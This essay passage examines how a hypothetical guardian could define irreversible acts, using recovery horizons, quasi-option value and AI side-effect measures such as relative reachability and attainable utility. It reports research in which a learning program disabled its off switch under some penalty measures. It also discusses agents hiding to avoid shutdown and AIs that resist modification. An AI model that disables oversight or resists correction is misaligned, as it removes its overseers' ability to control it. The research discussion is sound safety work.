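Once human effort counts towards recovery, cost matters as much as time. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility at the absolute end. A decision's place on the scale depends on how long its effects last, how much it costs to revoke, and how easily something else can substitute for what it removed. Removing a garden shed takes an afternoon, removing a highway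 takes far more work, and moving a capital city back to its old site might take a large share of a country's budget for years. No clear point in this series separates decisions that are expensive to reverse from those that are irreversible.

A legislature could still set a cost limit, for example by defining an act as irreversible if undoing it would cost more than 1 per cent of a year's world output. But the guardian would have to forecast a cost that people might not pay until centuries later. Suppose undoing some project would cost a full year's world output today. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 350 years, it would be about a thousand times larger, and the same repair would cost roughly a tenth of 1 per cent of a year's output. Better technology might reduce the cost further. A guardian that was pessimistic about growth could therefore block far more than an optimistic one,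 which would find very little that exceeded the limit.

Builders could also keep each step under the limit. One house beside a highway adds almost nothing to the cost of removing the road, but after 10,000 houses nobody will remove it. The guardian can object only if it counts the steps together, but then every new house is part of a project it may stop.

Whether recovery is practical also depends on who is affected. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, argue that a change is irreversible only for a particular party, which may be one person or all of humanity. On their definition, the effects must be likely to last at least as long as that party does, and the party must be unable to acquire the means to undo them. The effects must also destroy something that the party has reason to think is irreplaceable, or create something that it has reason to think has no equivalent.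 For example, the Tanzanian government gave foreign investors 99-year leases on land. Tanzania can wait that long, so the leases may be reversible for the country, but the farmers who used the land will die before the leases expire.

Pols and Romijn wanted a definition under which some changes are irreversible and others are not. Tying the horizon to a party's lifetime achieves this for a farmer or a village, but it works less well for a guardian. If the party is an individual citizen, most lasting laws are irreversible because one citizen cannot repeal them, so the guardian could overrule any parliament. If the party is humanity, its lifetime may be millions of years, and it may acquire enormous resources in that time. Pols and Romijn count the melting of the Greenland ice sheet as irreversible for humanity as a whole, but that seems right only for a humanity with something like today's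 means. The definition also requires that the loss be irreplaceable. Pols and Romijn note that someone who values the Eiffel Tower for itself would not accept a rebuilt one as a substitute, so the guardian would again have to know what people are right to value.

### Choosing a horizon for a very long future

If irreversibility is defined by recovery time, a longer horizon lets a guardian block less, because it gives every kind of damage more time to be repaired. This is the reverse of the usual effect of planning for a longer future, which is to make people more cautious. A guardian with a 100-year horizon could block a law that would hold for 500 years. With a 10,000-year horizon, it would have to let the law pass, along with a tyranny that was likely to last 5,000 years. A thousand years is as small a part of a million-year civilization's history as a month is of an 80-year life, but about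 40 generations of people would live through it.

How the six test actions are classified depends heavily on the horizon chosen. The table counts an action as irreversible if recovery, with human help, would take longer than the horizon. The recovery times are rough assumptions. The one for the probes comes from the earlier example of a chase near light speed, and the one for the highway is based on the fact that Roman roads still influence where European towns stand. The figure of 500 years is only a placeholder for how long a charter would last, which is a separate question.

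| Test action | Assumed recovery time | 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching self-replicating probes | 1,100 years, to catch them | Irreversible | Reversible | Reversible |
| Letting a species die out | 500,000 years, for another species to evolve into its role | Irreversible | Irreversible | Reversible |
| Adopting an unamendable charter | 500 years, until people abandon it | Irreversible | Reversible | Reversible |
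| Creating an AI that resists modification | No limit, if it can maintain itself | Irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| Building a highway | 2,000 years, for its effect on towns and trade to fade | Irreversible | Reversible | Reversible |
| Refusing for a century to settle space | Never, for the galaxies that pass out of reach | Irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |

With a 100-year horizon, the guardian could block all six. With a 10,000-year horizon, it would have to permit the highway, the probes and the charter. With a million-year horizon, it could block only the AI and the refusal. On these assumptions, any horizon that lets the guardian block the probes and the charter also lets it block the highway, because the highway's effects last longer than the charter or the chase after the probes.

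The results depend on the assumptions. If no pursuer can catch the probes, their launch is irreversible at every horizon. If the guardian ignores towns and trade and considers only the land under the highway, a crew can restore it within a few years. At the 100-year horizon, the highway then counts as reversible and the other five actions as irreversible. That is close to what supporters of a long reflection would want, apart from the refusal. But it requires the guardian to disregard a lasting change in where people live, and a person whose home town declined after the highway bypassed it might reasonably disagree with that choice.

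A less arbitrary horizon might be the end of the long reflection, since the pause is meant to leave people a free choice then. A change would count as irreversible if people couldn't undo it by that date. But estimates of the reflection's length run from a few centuries to a million years, which covers most of the range in the table. The time remaining would also shrink as the reflection went on. In the 100th year of a 1,000-year reflection, a company could clear a forest that takes 150 years to regrow, but in the 900th year the guardian could stop it. Nobody knows in advance when people will finish reflecting, so someone has to estimate the date, and if the guardian does, it can enlarge its own veto by announcing that the end is near.

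## Option value: irreversibility as the loss of choices worth having

A definition based on recovery time measures how long a change lasts but ignores how much it matters. A scratch on a boulder may outlast an empire, so a guardian that counted only years would have more reason to block the scratch than the empire. Economists treat an irreversible act as a loss because it removes choices that people might later want to make, and the loss is large only if those choices are worth a lot.

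### Charging for lost options

Two versions of this idea appeared in 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to log a virgin redwood forest or keep it for recreation. The authorities do not yet know how much the forest is worth. They may find out later, but if they have already cut the trees, they can no longer choose to keep the forest. Arrow and Fisher concluded, in a sentence Sunstein quotes, that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

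Claude Henry considered a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners often replace an uncertain benefit with its average and then pick the plan with the highest total. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk. They ignore that they will know more later and can use that knowledge only if they still have a choice.

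The missing amount is called quasi-option value, the extra expected value of keeping a choice open because one will learn more before making it. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older notion of option value that depends on people's dislike of risk, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis. Quasi-option value arises only if people are uncertain, can expect to learn more, and cannot undo at least one of the choices.

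### A forest in two periods

Suppose developing a forest yields 5 in each of two periods, or 10 in all if work starts now. Preserving it yields nothing in the first period and, in the second, either 12 with probability p or nothing. People learn which before the second period begins. They cannot restore the forest once they have developed it.

If people wait, they will preserve the forest if it turns out to be worth 12, and develop it for 5 if it does not:

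value of waiting = 12p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 7p

Developing now is worth 10, so waiting is better only if p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A guardian that compared the two options would block development if p were above that figure and permit it if p were below.

The quasi-option value is how much more waiting is worth to someone who will learn than to someone who won't. Someone who learns nothing has to choose for the second period by expected value, and so expects the larger of 5 and 12p. At p = 0.4, waiting is worth 7.8 with learning and 5 without it, so the quasi-option value is 2.8. At p = 0.8, the figures are 10.6 and 9.6, and the quasi-option value is 1.0.

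*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann 1985) describes this amount as a shadow tax on development that corrects the choice of a planner who ignores learning. At p = 0.8, such a planner compares 10 with 9.6 and develops. A tax of 1.0 lowers the value of development to 9, so the planner waits. At p = 0.4 the tax is 2.8, but development is still worth more, at 7.2 against 5. Arrow and Fisher weighed the lost option against the benefits of an irreversible act, so on their account such an act could still be the right one.

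| p | Value of waiting | Better choice | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.4 | Develop now | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 7.8 | Develop now | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 9.2 | Develop now | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 10.6 | Wait | 1.0 |
| 1 | 12 | Wait | 0 |

A guardian therefore should not block whatever destroys a lot of quasi-option value. With a threshold of 2.5, the guardian would block development at p = 0.4, where developing is better, and permit it at p = 0.8, where waiting is better. At p = 1 the quasi-option value is zero because people have nothing left to learn, even though development would certainly destroy something worth more than it yields.

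*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) compares quasi-option value with a measure that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investments, which is how much people gain from being able to postpone a decision rather than having to choose now or never. In the forest example, this gain is zero at p = 0.4 and 0.6 at p = 0.8. Traeger shows that waiting is the better choice whenever the gain is positive, so the Dixit-Pindyck measure would make a safer trigger for a veto. But it too is zero at p = 1, since people who had to decide at once would preserve the forest forever. The OECD chapter uses the name quasi-option value for a third quantity, the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment, which is −2.2 at p = 0.4. Anyone who wrote "lost option value" into a guardian's charter would have to specify which measure they meant.

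The simplest trigger is how much more waiting is worth than acting now, which is 7p − 5 in the example. This difference is −2.2 at p = 0.4, 0.6 at p = 0.8, and 2 at p = 1.

### What the calculation takes for granted

This arithmetic assumes that developing the forest is irreversible; it does not show it. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) list irreversibility first among the assumptions of their model in *Option Value*. The OECD chapter makes the same assumption but concedes that in practice there are "many gradations of irreversibility". For example, a forest that grows back on abandoned farmland may look just like the old one but differ in its ecology.

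The example can allow for this by supposing that people could restore the forest at the start of the second period at a cost of c. If the forest proved to be worth 12, they would restore it as long as c was less than 7, because it would be worth 7 more than the development. When c is less than 7, waiting beats developing now only if p times c is more than 5. At p = 0.8, the guardian should block the development if restoration would cost more than 6.25. If restoration would cost less than 5, the guardian should never block it, whatever p is. At a cost of 7 or more, nobody would restore the forest, so the development is irreversible for practical purposes.

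The guardian thus needs to know c, the cost of undoing the act, before it can start, and c may depend on technology centuries away. Option value cannot replace a definition of irreversibility, but given one, it can show how much a particular act's irreversibility matters. This lets the guardian ignore the scratch on the boulder, which is permanent but takes away no choice that anyone is likely to want.

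### Whose probabilities, and whose values

The verdict also depends on the guardian's own estimates of p and of what the forest could be worth. A guardian that puts p at 0.7 permits the development, and one that puts it at 0.75 blocks it. If a guardian thinks the forest could be worth 20 rather than 12, it blocks development whenever p exceeds one third. If it thinks the forest could be worth only 9, it never blocks. A legislature could fix the threshold in advance, but the guardian would still have to estimate p, because no instrument measures it.

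The length of the future matters even more. Suppose the second period lasts 100 times as long as the first, with the same yields per unit of time. Developing now is worth 505, and waiting is worth 500 + 700p, so the guardian should block if p is above 1/140, or about 0.7 per cent. A longer future therefore lets the guardian block more, whereas under a recovery-time definition a longer horizon lets it block less. If the future lasts millions of years, a very small chance of regret would be enough to block almost any irreversible action.

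Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper shows roughly how an economist would put numbers on option value. Their example is a perennial wild relative of maize from a remote part of Mexico, which might help breeders produce a cheaper crop. They assume a 25 per cent chance that preserving its habitat will bring any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90 per cent chance that developing the land will, up to $7 billion. The expected future benefits of development are about four times those of preservation, $3.11 billion against $0.76 billion. Even so, the option value is $328 million, and development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that. The example is partly hypothetical, and other percentages would have given a different answer.

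Fisher and Hanemann also suggest asking the planner directly what the information would be worth. They warn that the most a planner would pay for it may differ from the least the planner would accept to go without it. Using this method with a guardian would be dangerous, because the guardian could enlarge its own veto by naming a higher figure.

Field studies do not provide a standard figure either. The OECD chapter describes work on Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, by contrast, the cost of committing before they could learn more was over 75 per cent of the average amount they would pay.

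### When waiting teaches nothing

The forest example has so far assumed that people learn what the forest is worth by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper also considers cases in which people learn only by developing. An oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Having to develop in order to learn strengthens the case for some development, though perhaps not much. Suppose clearing 1 per cent of the forest is the only way to learn what the rest is worth. At p = 0.8, this trial is worth 10.59, almost as much as waiting for free information, while a ban on all clearing is worth only 9.6.

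Fisher and Hanemann think such cases are uncommon in environmental policy, because biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone clearing it. They may be more common in a long reflection. People might not know what life in a Martian colony would be like, or whether it would be good, until some of them tried it. The guardian would have to decide whether a proposed colony was small enough to count as a trial.

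*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not if people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

Where waiting does teach something, quasi-option value supports a delay, not a permanent ban. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes paying a premium to freeze the status quo while people gather information. American courts sometimes order such a freeze. In a 1989 case that Sunstein's earlier paper discusses, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, argued that courts should consider halting a project if officials had approved it without the required environmental study. Officials rarely tear down what they have nearly finished, so a late study may change nothing. A guardian's veto could likewise lapse once the study was complete.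 But a study of what humanity should value has no obvious end, and a guardian could always claim that people had more to learn.

### Choices for people with better values

People hope to learn partly about morality during a long reflection. Moral option value is the worth of keeping choices open for people whose values may improve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that because people do not yet know which outcomes would be best, they should preserve their ability to recognise value and to steer the future accordingly. Rozendal quotes and disputes this argument in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a master's thesis.

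The guardian still has to make judgments about values, even if later people will decide whether the forest matters. It has to estimate p, which now stands for the chance that the correct values rate the forest at 12. It also has to put rival moral views on one scale. If one view holds that forests have rights and another that only human welfare counts, neither view determines how many units of welfare a right is worth.

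There is a further quantity to estimate, which is how likely later people are to choose well. Let r be the probability that they make the right choice about the forest, whichever that is. Then:

value of waiting = p[12r + 5(1 − r)] + (1 − p)5r = 5p + 5r + 2pr

If later people never err, r is 1 and the formula gives 5 + 7p, as before. At p = 0.8, waiting beats developing now only if r is above about 0.91, so a guardian that expected later people to choose wrongly one time in seven would let the developers go ahead.

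*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an online discussion of human extinction, raises a similar objection. Some people argue that preventing extinction is worthwhile even if the future might be bad, because later generations could still decide, for example, not to settle space. The discussion replies that later generations would refrain on moral grounds only if they had fairly good values and were not very selfish, and such people would probably settle space in a fairly good way anyway. People with bad values would make worse decisions than people could make today, so the option is worth least in the futures where it is most needed.

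A guardian that came to believe people's values were getting worse would therefore have less reason to protect their choices, and might even favour fixing today's values for good. Sunstein calls the benefit of giving up flexibility precommitment value. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to ruin his judgment, and a constitution can bind a nation for similar reasons. An unamendable ban on slavery has precommitment value for anyone who fears that a later generation might bring slavery back. So moral option value widens the guardian's discretion, because the guardian must judge the character of future generations as well as the worth of forests.

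### Serious harms, sunk costs and unique losses

People who talk about lost options use "irreversible" in two senses, which Sunstein separates. In the first, a change is irreversible if people cannot restore the earlier state of affairs, or can do so only with extreme difficulty in the time that matters. Irreversibility is then part of how serious a harm is. Pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill, partly because the dead do not recover. In the second, economic sense, a decision is irreversible if its cost is sunk, meaning that it cannot be recovered.

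The two meanings can give opposite results. A failed advertising campaign is entirely a sunk cost but does no serious harm. Signing a world charter costs almost nothing, but its effects might be very serious. A veto based on sunk costs would cover most ordinary business but not the charter. A veto based on seriousness would cover the charter only if the guardian already knew which effects were bad.

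Sunstein also contrasts option value with a conception of irreversibility from environmental ethics. People who mourn a lost species usually mean that the loss was incommensurable, or different in kind from a loss of money or some other good, and not only that it was expensive. Nothing could replace the species. Sunstein also gives the example of a wild river, because an artificial watercourse would lack its origins and history. Such things are still not infinitely valuable. People will pay only so much to save an endangered species, and parents take some precautions for their children but not others.

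Uniqueness has two advantages over option value as a test for a guardian. It requires no estimate of p, and it covers losses about which people have nothing left to learn. If everyone already knows exactly what a species is worth, its extinction destroys no quasi-option value, but the uniqueness test still covers the loss.

Sunstein admits, though, that this conception is hard to apply. Everything is unique if described in enough detail, including every old lane that a highway might cut through. A rule could protect only the last of each kind, but then somebody has to decide what counts as a kind. The bucardo, the wild goat that biologists tried to clone, was a subspecies of the Iberian ibex, and other ibex still live in Spain. Whether its extinction destroyed a kind or only a variety depends on how finely one classifies goats. Sunstein adds in his 2018 paper that outsiders may never know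 whether an attempt to repair a loss is enough for the people who suffered it. A guardian of the whole world would face this problem nearly everywhere.

A uniqueness criterion also misses most of the cases that worry supporters of a long reflection. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, a faction could seize an unremarkable one without taking the last of anything. An unamendable charter or an AI that resists modification need not destroy any unique object either. In these cases people lose the ability to choose differently later, which option value at least measures.

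### The six test actions

Suppose the guardian may block an irreversible act if waiting would be better than acting now by more than a fixed threshold. This rule still needs a separate test for which acts are irreversible. If all six test actions count as irreversible to some extent, the likely verdicts are as follows.

| Test action | What people might learn by waiting | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
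| Launching self-replicating probes | Whether to settle other galaxies, and who should have them | Block |
| Letting a species die out | Whether the species is useful, or matters in itself | Depends on the guardian's estimates |
| Adopting an unamendable charter | Whether the clause is a mistake | Block if the guardian trusts later generations, permit if it fears them |
| Creating an AI that resists modification | Whether its aims are the right ones | Block, unless the guardian is already sure of those aims |
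| Building a highway | Usually very little | Usually permit |
| Refusing for a century to settle space | Nothing, since the alternative to refusing is to start settling now | Permit |

The conclusion about the probes is the most secure. A century's delay puts about one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. If that is the only loss from waiting, and a better plan would double the value of the rest, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of finding such a plan is more than about 1 in 50 million. Guardians with very different values could agree on that. They might disagree again if some of them also counted the lives settlers could have lived during the century, or the risk that humanity would die out before launching anything.

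Under the option-value definition, the refusal is also not irreversible, though it was at every horizon under the recovery-time definition. People who refuse for a century can still choose what to do with nearly all the galaxies now in reach.

The highway is less safe from a veto than the table suggests, since Henry's own example of an irreversible decision was a highway. A guardian that valued the forests around Paris enough could have blocked the ring road.

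As with a limit on repair costs, people could get around the threshold by dividing up the damage. Suppose 100 wild grasses carry the same useful gene, and each grows in a different farmer's field. Losing any one of the first 99 removes almost no option value, because breeders can still get the gene from the others, but losing the last one removes all of it. The guardian would let 99 farmers plough their fields and then stop the hundredth from doing the same.

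## Reachability: which states of the world can still be reached

A guardian who uses option value has to estimate what each lost choice is worth. Computer scientists trying to prevent accidental damage by AI systems have looked for a measure that doesn't need this estimate. They ask which states of the world someone could still bring about after an act. By this measure, an act is irreversible if it puts some states permanently out of reach.

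In chess, for example, if each player moves a knight out and back, the pieces return to where they were. But a pawn never moves backwards, so a single pawn move rules out every position in which that pawn is still on its starting square. A player can tell this without judging which positions are good.

### The formal model

Researchers usually describe such a world as a Markov decision process. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, like the position of every piece on a chessboard. In each state the decision-maker can take certain actions, and transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state. A policy is a plan that names an action for every state that might come up.

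Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use this model to define how reachable a state y is from a state x:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps a policy takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so γ^N shrinks as N grows. If the policy never reaches y, γ^N counts as zero. "Max" means that the definition uses the best policy available.

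Suppose one step is a year and people want to get rid of a world charter. Going to court would certainly work but would take 100 years. A revolt would take ten years and succeed half the time, but a failed revolt would make the charter permanent. With γ = 0.99, going to court scores 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and revolting scores 0.5 × 0.99^10, or about 0.45. The reachability of a world without the charter is the higher of the two, 0.45.

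Without discounting, γ is 1, so every journey that arrives counts as 1, however long it takes. The average is then the probability of ever arriving. Going to court scores 1 and revolting scores 0.5, so the reachability is 1.

If nothing depends on chance, a policy either reaches a given state or doesn't, so undiscounted reachability is always 1 or 0. One possible bright-line rule is that the guardian may block an act if nobody could ever return to the state before it. This rule doesn't require anyone to choose a horizon, a budget or a price. But it doesn't account for how long the return takes, so, like a very long recovery horizon, it would allow a 5,000-year tyranny that could eventually be undone. Where chance matters, the best policy might have a 70 per cent chance of returning to the earlier state, and someone would have to decide whether that is enough.

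Discounting takes time into account, but it makes reachability a matter of degree. A state 69 years away scores one half with γ = 0.99, as does a state about 6,900 years away with γ = 0.9999. Whoever sets γ therefore has the same power as someone who sets the horizon in a definition based on recovery time.

### One vase or a hundred

The simplest way to turn R into a measure of damage is to take 1 − R(x; b), where x is the state after the act and b is the baseline state it is compared with. Krakovna and colleagues call this unreachability. If someone breaks a vase that nobody can mend, the earlier state can never be reached again, so the score is 1, and it would still be 1 if they broke a hundred vases. A guardian using this measure could not distinguish the loss of one beetle species from the loss of every wild animal.

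Krakovna and colleagues multiply their measure of lost reachability by a weight and subtract the result from the reward a program earns for its task. If a program could save a second by walking into a vase, the penalty would exceed the gain, so it walks around the vase. Making an omelette also destroys the eggs for good, but a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. A flat ban on making earlier states unreachable would forbid the omelette regardless of how much anyone wanted it. A veto works like a flat ban, so a guardian would have to either forbid omelettes or judge how much they are worth.

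Relative reachability distinguishes small losses from large ones. It is the average loss in the reachability of all states, compared with the baseline:

relative reachability = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s, and |S| is the number of states. Taking the maximum with zero counts only losses, so a state that has become easier to reach does not offset one that has become harder.

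A room with three vases, each whole or broken, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states, and people can reach all eight while every vase is whole. Breaking one vase leaves four states within reach, so without discounting, the score, which is the share of states lost, is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking two leaves two states, for a score of 0.75, and breaking all three leaves one, for 0.875. These scores are in the right order, but their sizes are odd. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first still scores 0.5, and breaking all hundred scores just under 1. Breaking a hundred vases therefore scores less than twice as much as breaking one, because the measure counts combinations of whole and broken vases rather than individual vases.

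A guardian also needs a cut-off score above which it blocks an act. If the cut-off is zero, the guardian again treats breaking one vase the same as breaking a hundred. If the cut-off is any higher, someone has to choose the number, and the rule is no longer as clear as the yes-or-no test.

Attainable utility, the other main repair, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, reason that breaking expensive factory equipment gets in the way of many different aims, probably including whichever aim is the right one. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, slightly simplified, the measure is:

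attainable utility = (1/|G|) × Σ |V_g(b) − V_g(x)|

G is a set of goals, and V_g(x) is how well the best policy could achieve goal g starting from x. If each goal is to be in one particular state and only losses count, the result is close to relative reachability.

The goals need not be good. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, usually 30 at a time, and found that as few as five were enough to make a program cautious. This would suit a guardian that must not rely on values still under reflection. The designers still had to choose how heavily to weigh the measure against the task. In one test, the program caused side effects when the weight was small and never finished its task when the weight was above 1.

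The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because a program about to be shut down could pursue more goals by hiding than by doing nothing, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize hiding. An AI guardian facing retirement would be in the same position. But counting gains also discourages desirable changes, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. The measure would penalize a vaccine that let millions of people do things they could not do before.

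### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline affects the verdict as much as the choice of measure. One option is the starting state, which for a guardian would be the world on the day it took office. But the world changes by itself. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state is unreachable, so a program that tries to preserve that state may take the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this fault "interference".

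A guardian whose baseline is the state of the world on its first day would regard a natural extinction, a river's change of course or the fading of a dialect as damage to prevent. A guardian with only a veto could not stop the river, because it may not order the engineering works required. But it could slow the loss of the dialect by blocking schools that teach in another language. It would then be using its veto against a change that no one had decided to make, and would end up trying to keep the world as it was when the guardian started.

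The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with what it would have been if the decision-maker had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the meal no longer counts as damage. But this baseline leads to a different problem, called offsetting. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and a program earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the program had done nothing, so the world with the rescued vase keeps differing from the baseline. The program can reduce its penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

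A guardian's equivalent of the vase might be a coastal town that engineers have saved with a sea wall. Without the engineers the town would be under water, so the guardian would count every year of its survival as a departure from the baseline. If someone later proposed to demolish the wall, the guardian would treat this as a return to the baseline and allow it.

Turner and colleagues introduced stepwise inaction, which resets the baseline at every step to the state that would have followed if the decision-maker had done nothing instead of its latest action. Each act then counts once, when it happens, and the decision-maker gains nothing by undoing a rescue. To catch delayed effects, such as putting a vase on a belt that will drop it two steps later, one has to run the world forward with and without the action and compare the two at each step. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average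 of these comparisons, giving later steps less weight.

This baseline is the most natural of the three for a veto because it judges one proposed act at a time, as a guardian must. Doing nothing always scores zero, so a century of refusing to settle space would not count as irreversible. But the baseline has two weaknesses that would matter to a guardian.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road that will crash if the driver does nothing for a moment. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee over the seats does no harm, so a measure that uses inaction as its baseline ignores the spill. Suppose two powers are racing to claim the same galaxy, and if either holds back, the other will take it. Each can then argue that its launch puts nothing out of reach that was not already lost, and the guardian would have to allow both. To avoid this, the baseline would have to assume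 that the guardian also stops the rival, so the verdict on one launch would depend on the guardian's plans for the other.

The second weakness is that each comparison starts from a world that earlier acts have already depleted. In the room with three vases, breaking them one at a time scores 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. A guardian with a cut-off of 0.6 would block someone from breaking all three at once, which scores 0.875, but would let them break the vases one after another. With a starting-state baseline, breaking the second vase would score 0.75 and the guardian would block it, but interference would return.

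### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested these combinations in gridworlds, small boards on which a program moves one square at a time. The program used tabular Q-learning: it kept a table of estimates of how good each action was in each state and updated it after every move. It trained for 9,000 episodes, exploring less and less, then played 1,000 more without exploring. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds and scaled the results so that 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the fault they were looking for.

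In the Box test, a box blocks the way to a goal. If the program takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner, and nothing can ever move it out. On a slightly longer route, the program pushes the box to the side, where it can still move it. The other two tests used the conveyor belts with the sushi and the vase.

| Test | Unreachability | Relative reachability and attainable utility |
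|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 with every baseline | Near 1 with every baseline |
| Sushi | No interference with any baseline | 0 with the starting state, near 1 with the other two |
| Vase, with discounting | 0 with inaction, good with the other two | Mostly 0 with inaction, good with the other two |

Unreachability failed on Box because pushing the box either way makes it impossible to restore the exact earlier arrangement. Both routes got the maximum penalty, so the program took the shorter one. Unreachability succeeded on Sushi only because the starting state was unreachable whatever the program did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't affect the program's choices. A guardian in this position would have no reason to prefer one act to another.

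On Vase, with relative reachability, the program put the vase back on the belt to break only when the measure used discounting. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so an undiscounted measure that counts only losses gives no penalty for it, and the program has nothing to offset. With discounting, even a reversible move is penalized. With discounted attainable utility, the program sometimes left the vase off the belt if the measure counted only losses, though Krakovna and colleagues suspect that it had not finished learning.

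In a further test, the program had an off switch that it could disable. With an inaction baseline, it disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that counted only losses, as Turner and colleagues' argument predicts, but not under those that counted every change.

These results come from toy problems in the late 2010s, and their lasting value is the list of faults they revealed. The failures are more informative than the successes. For each measure, the researchers tried eight weights and kept whichever gave the best behaviour, so a score of 0 means that no weight they tried helped. A score near 1 means only that some weight worked on a board built to expose one particular fault. The program also had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, which no guardian would have.

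### Getting home again

The idea of preserving the ability to return to earlier states is older than these measures. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, wanted robots to learn about their surroundings without wrecking themselves. Most learning methods of the time assumed that a robot could get from any state to any other, or in their words that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", but a helicopter that crashes may never fly again.

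They call a plan δ-safe if, whenever someone interrupts it, the robot can return home with probability at least δ, a threshold the designer chooses. They tested this with a simulated rover on the terrain of a real stretch of Mars, two kilometres by one. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees or less. They measured how much uncertainty about the terrain each plan removed over 15,000 steps.

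| Required chance of getting home | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| 98 per cent | 7,680 |
| 90 per cent | 12,660 |
| 70 per cent | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety rule learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. This supports the basic argument for a long reflection, that people who avoid traps may end up achieving more. But when the rover had to be certain it could return, it could not explore safely at all. A guardian that blocked every act with any chance of being permanent would leave humanity in the same position. If the guardian accepts some risk, someone has to choose δ, which is another cut-off.

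Moldovan and Abbeel also explain why nobody can classify single actions as safe or unsafe. In one of their examples, the same first move can begin a plan that is safe at the 80 per cent level or one that is certain to end in a trap, depending on what the robot does next. A guardian that rules on one act at a time has the same difficulty with a rocket test, which could lead to a recallable survey of nearby stars or to the seizure of a galaxy. The guardian would have to judge the plan behind the test, and people can change or conceal their plans.

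In a second example, the robot is sure that a way back exists, but two paths are equally likely to be it. Moldovan and Abbeel treat the move as unsafe, because their definition requires one return plan that works well enough across all the possibilities. The maximum in Krakovna and colleagues' formula takes the transition probabilities as known. A guardian that calculated reachability separately for each possible world would find a way back in both and wrongly call the move reversible.

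Even when all the odds are known, working out whether a δ-safe plan exists can be too hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that this problem is NP-hard in general by showing that any puzzle of a well-known type can be turned into a question about safe plans. In these puzzles, the task is to determine whether many variables can each be set to true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 combinations, and most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every large puzzle of this type in a practical time.

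They get around this with a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Every plan that passes is safe, but the condition also rejects some safe plans. In one grid example, the method estimated the risk at twice its true value. A guardian that used such a shortcut would sometimes block acts that people could easily have undone, and the people affected would have no quick way to prove the guardian wrong.

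In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) consider what to do when the odds are unknown too. In their example, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the only way to tell the actions apart is to try one. Their solution is to let the learner ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the learner's average shortfall compared with the mentor goes to zero over time, and so does the rate at which it needs to ask.

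The result depends on having a mentor who already knows which actions to avoid. An AI surgeon can ask a human surgeon, but a civilization deciding whether to release probes can't ask anyone who has done it before, and it doesn't have many similar past cases to rely on.

### Reversibility in AI agents

The subject has become practical since 2025 because AI agents now edit files, move money and change records on people's behalf. Exact relative reachability is of little use to them because it requires the reachability between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues found impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that such measures need observable states, while advanced agents work in settings that nobody can fully observe. Even in ordinary software, an agent may fail to track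 what it has already done. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), Li (2026) found that leading agents repeated a change to stored data in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes in which the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

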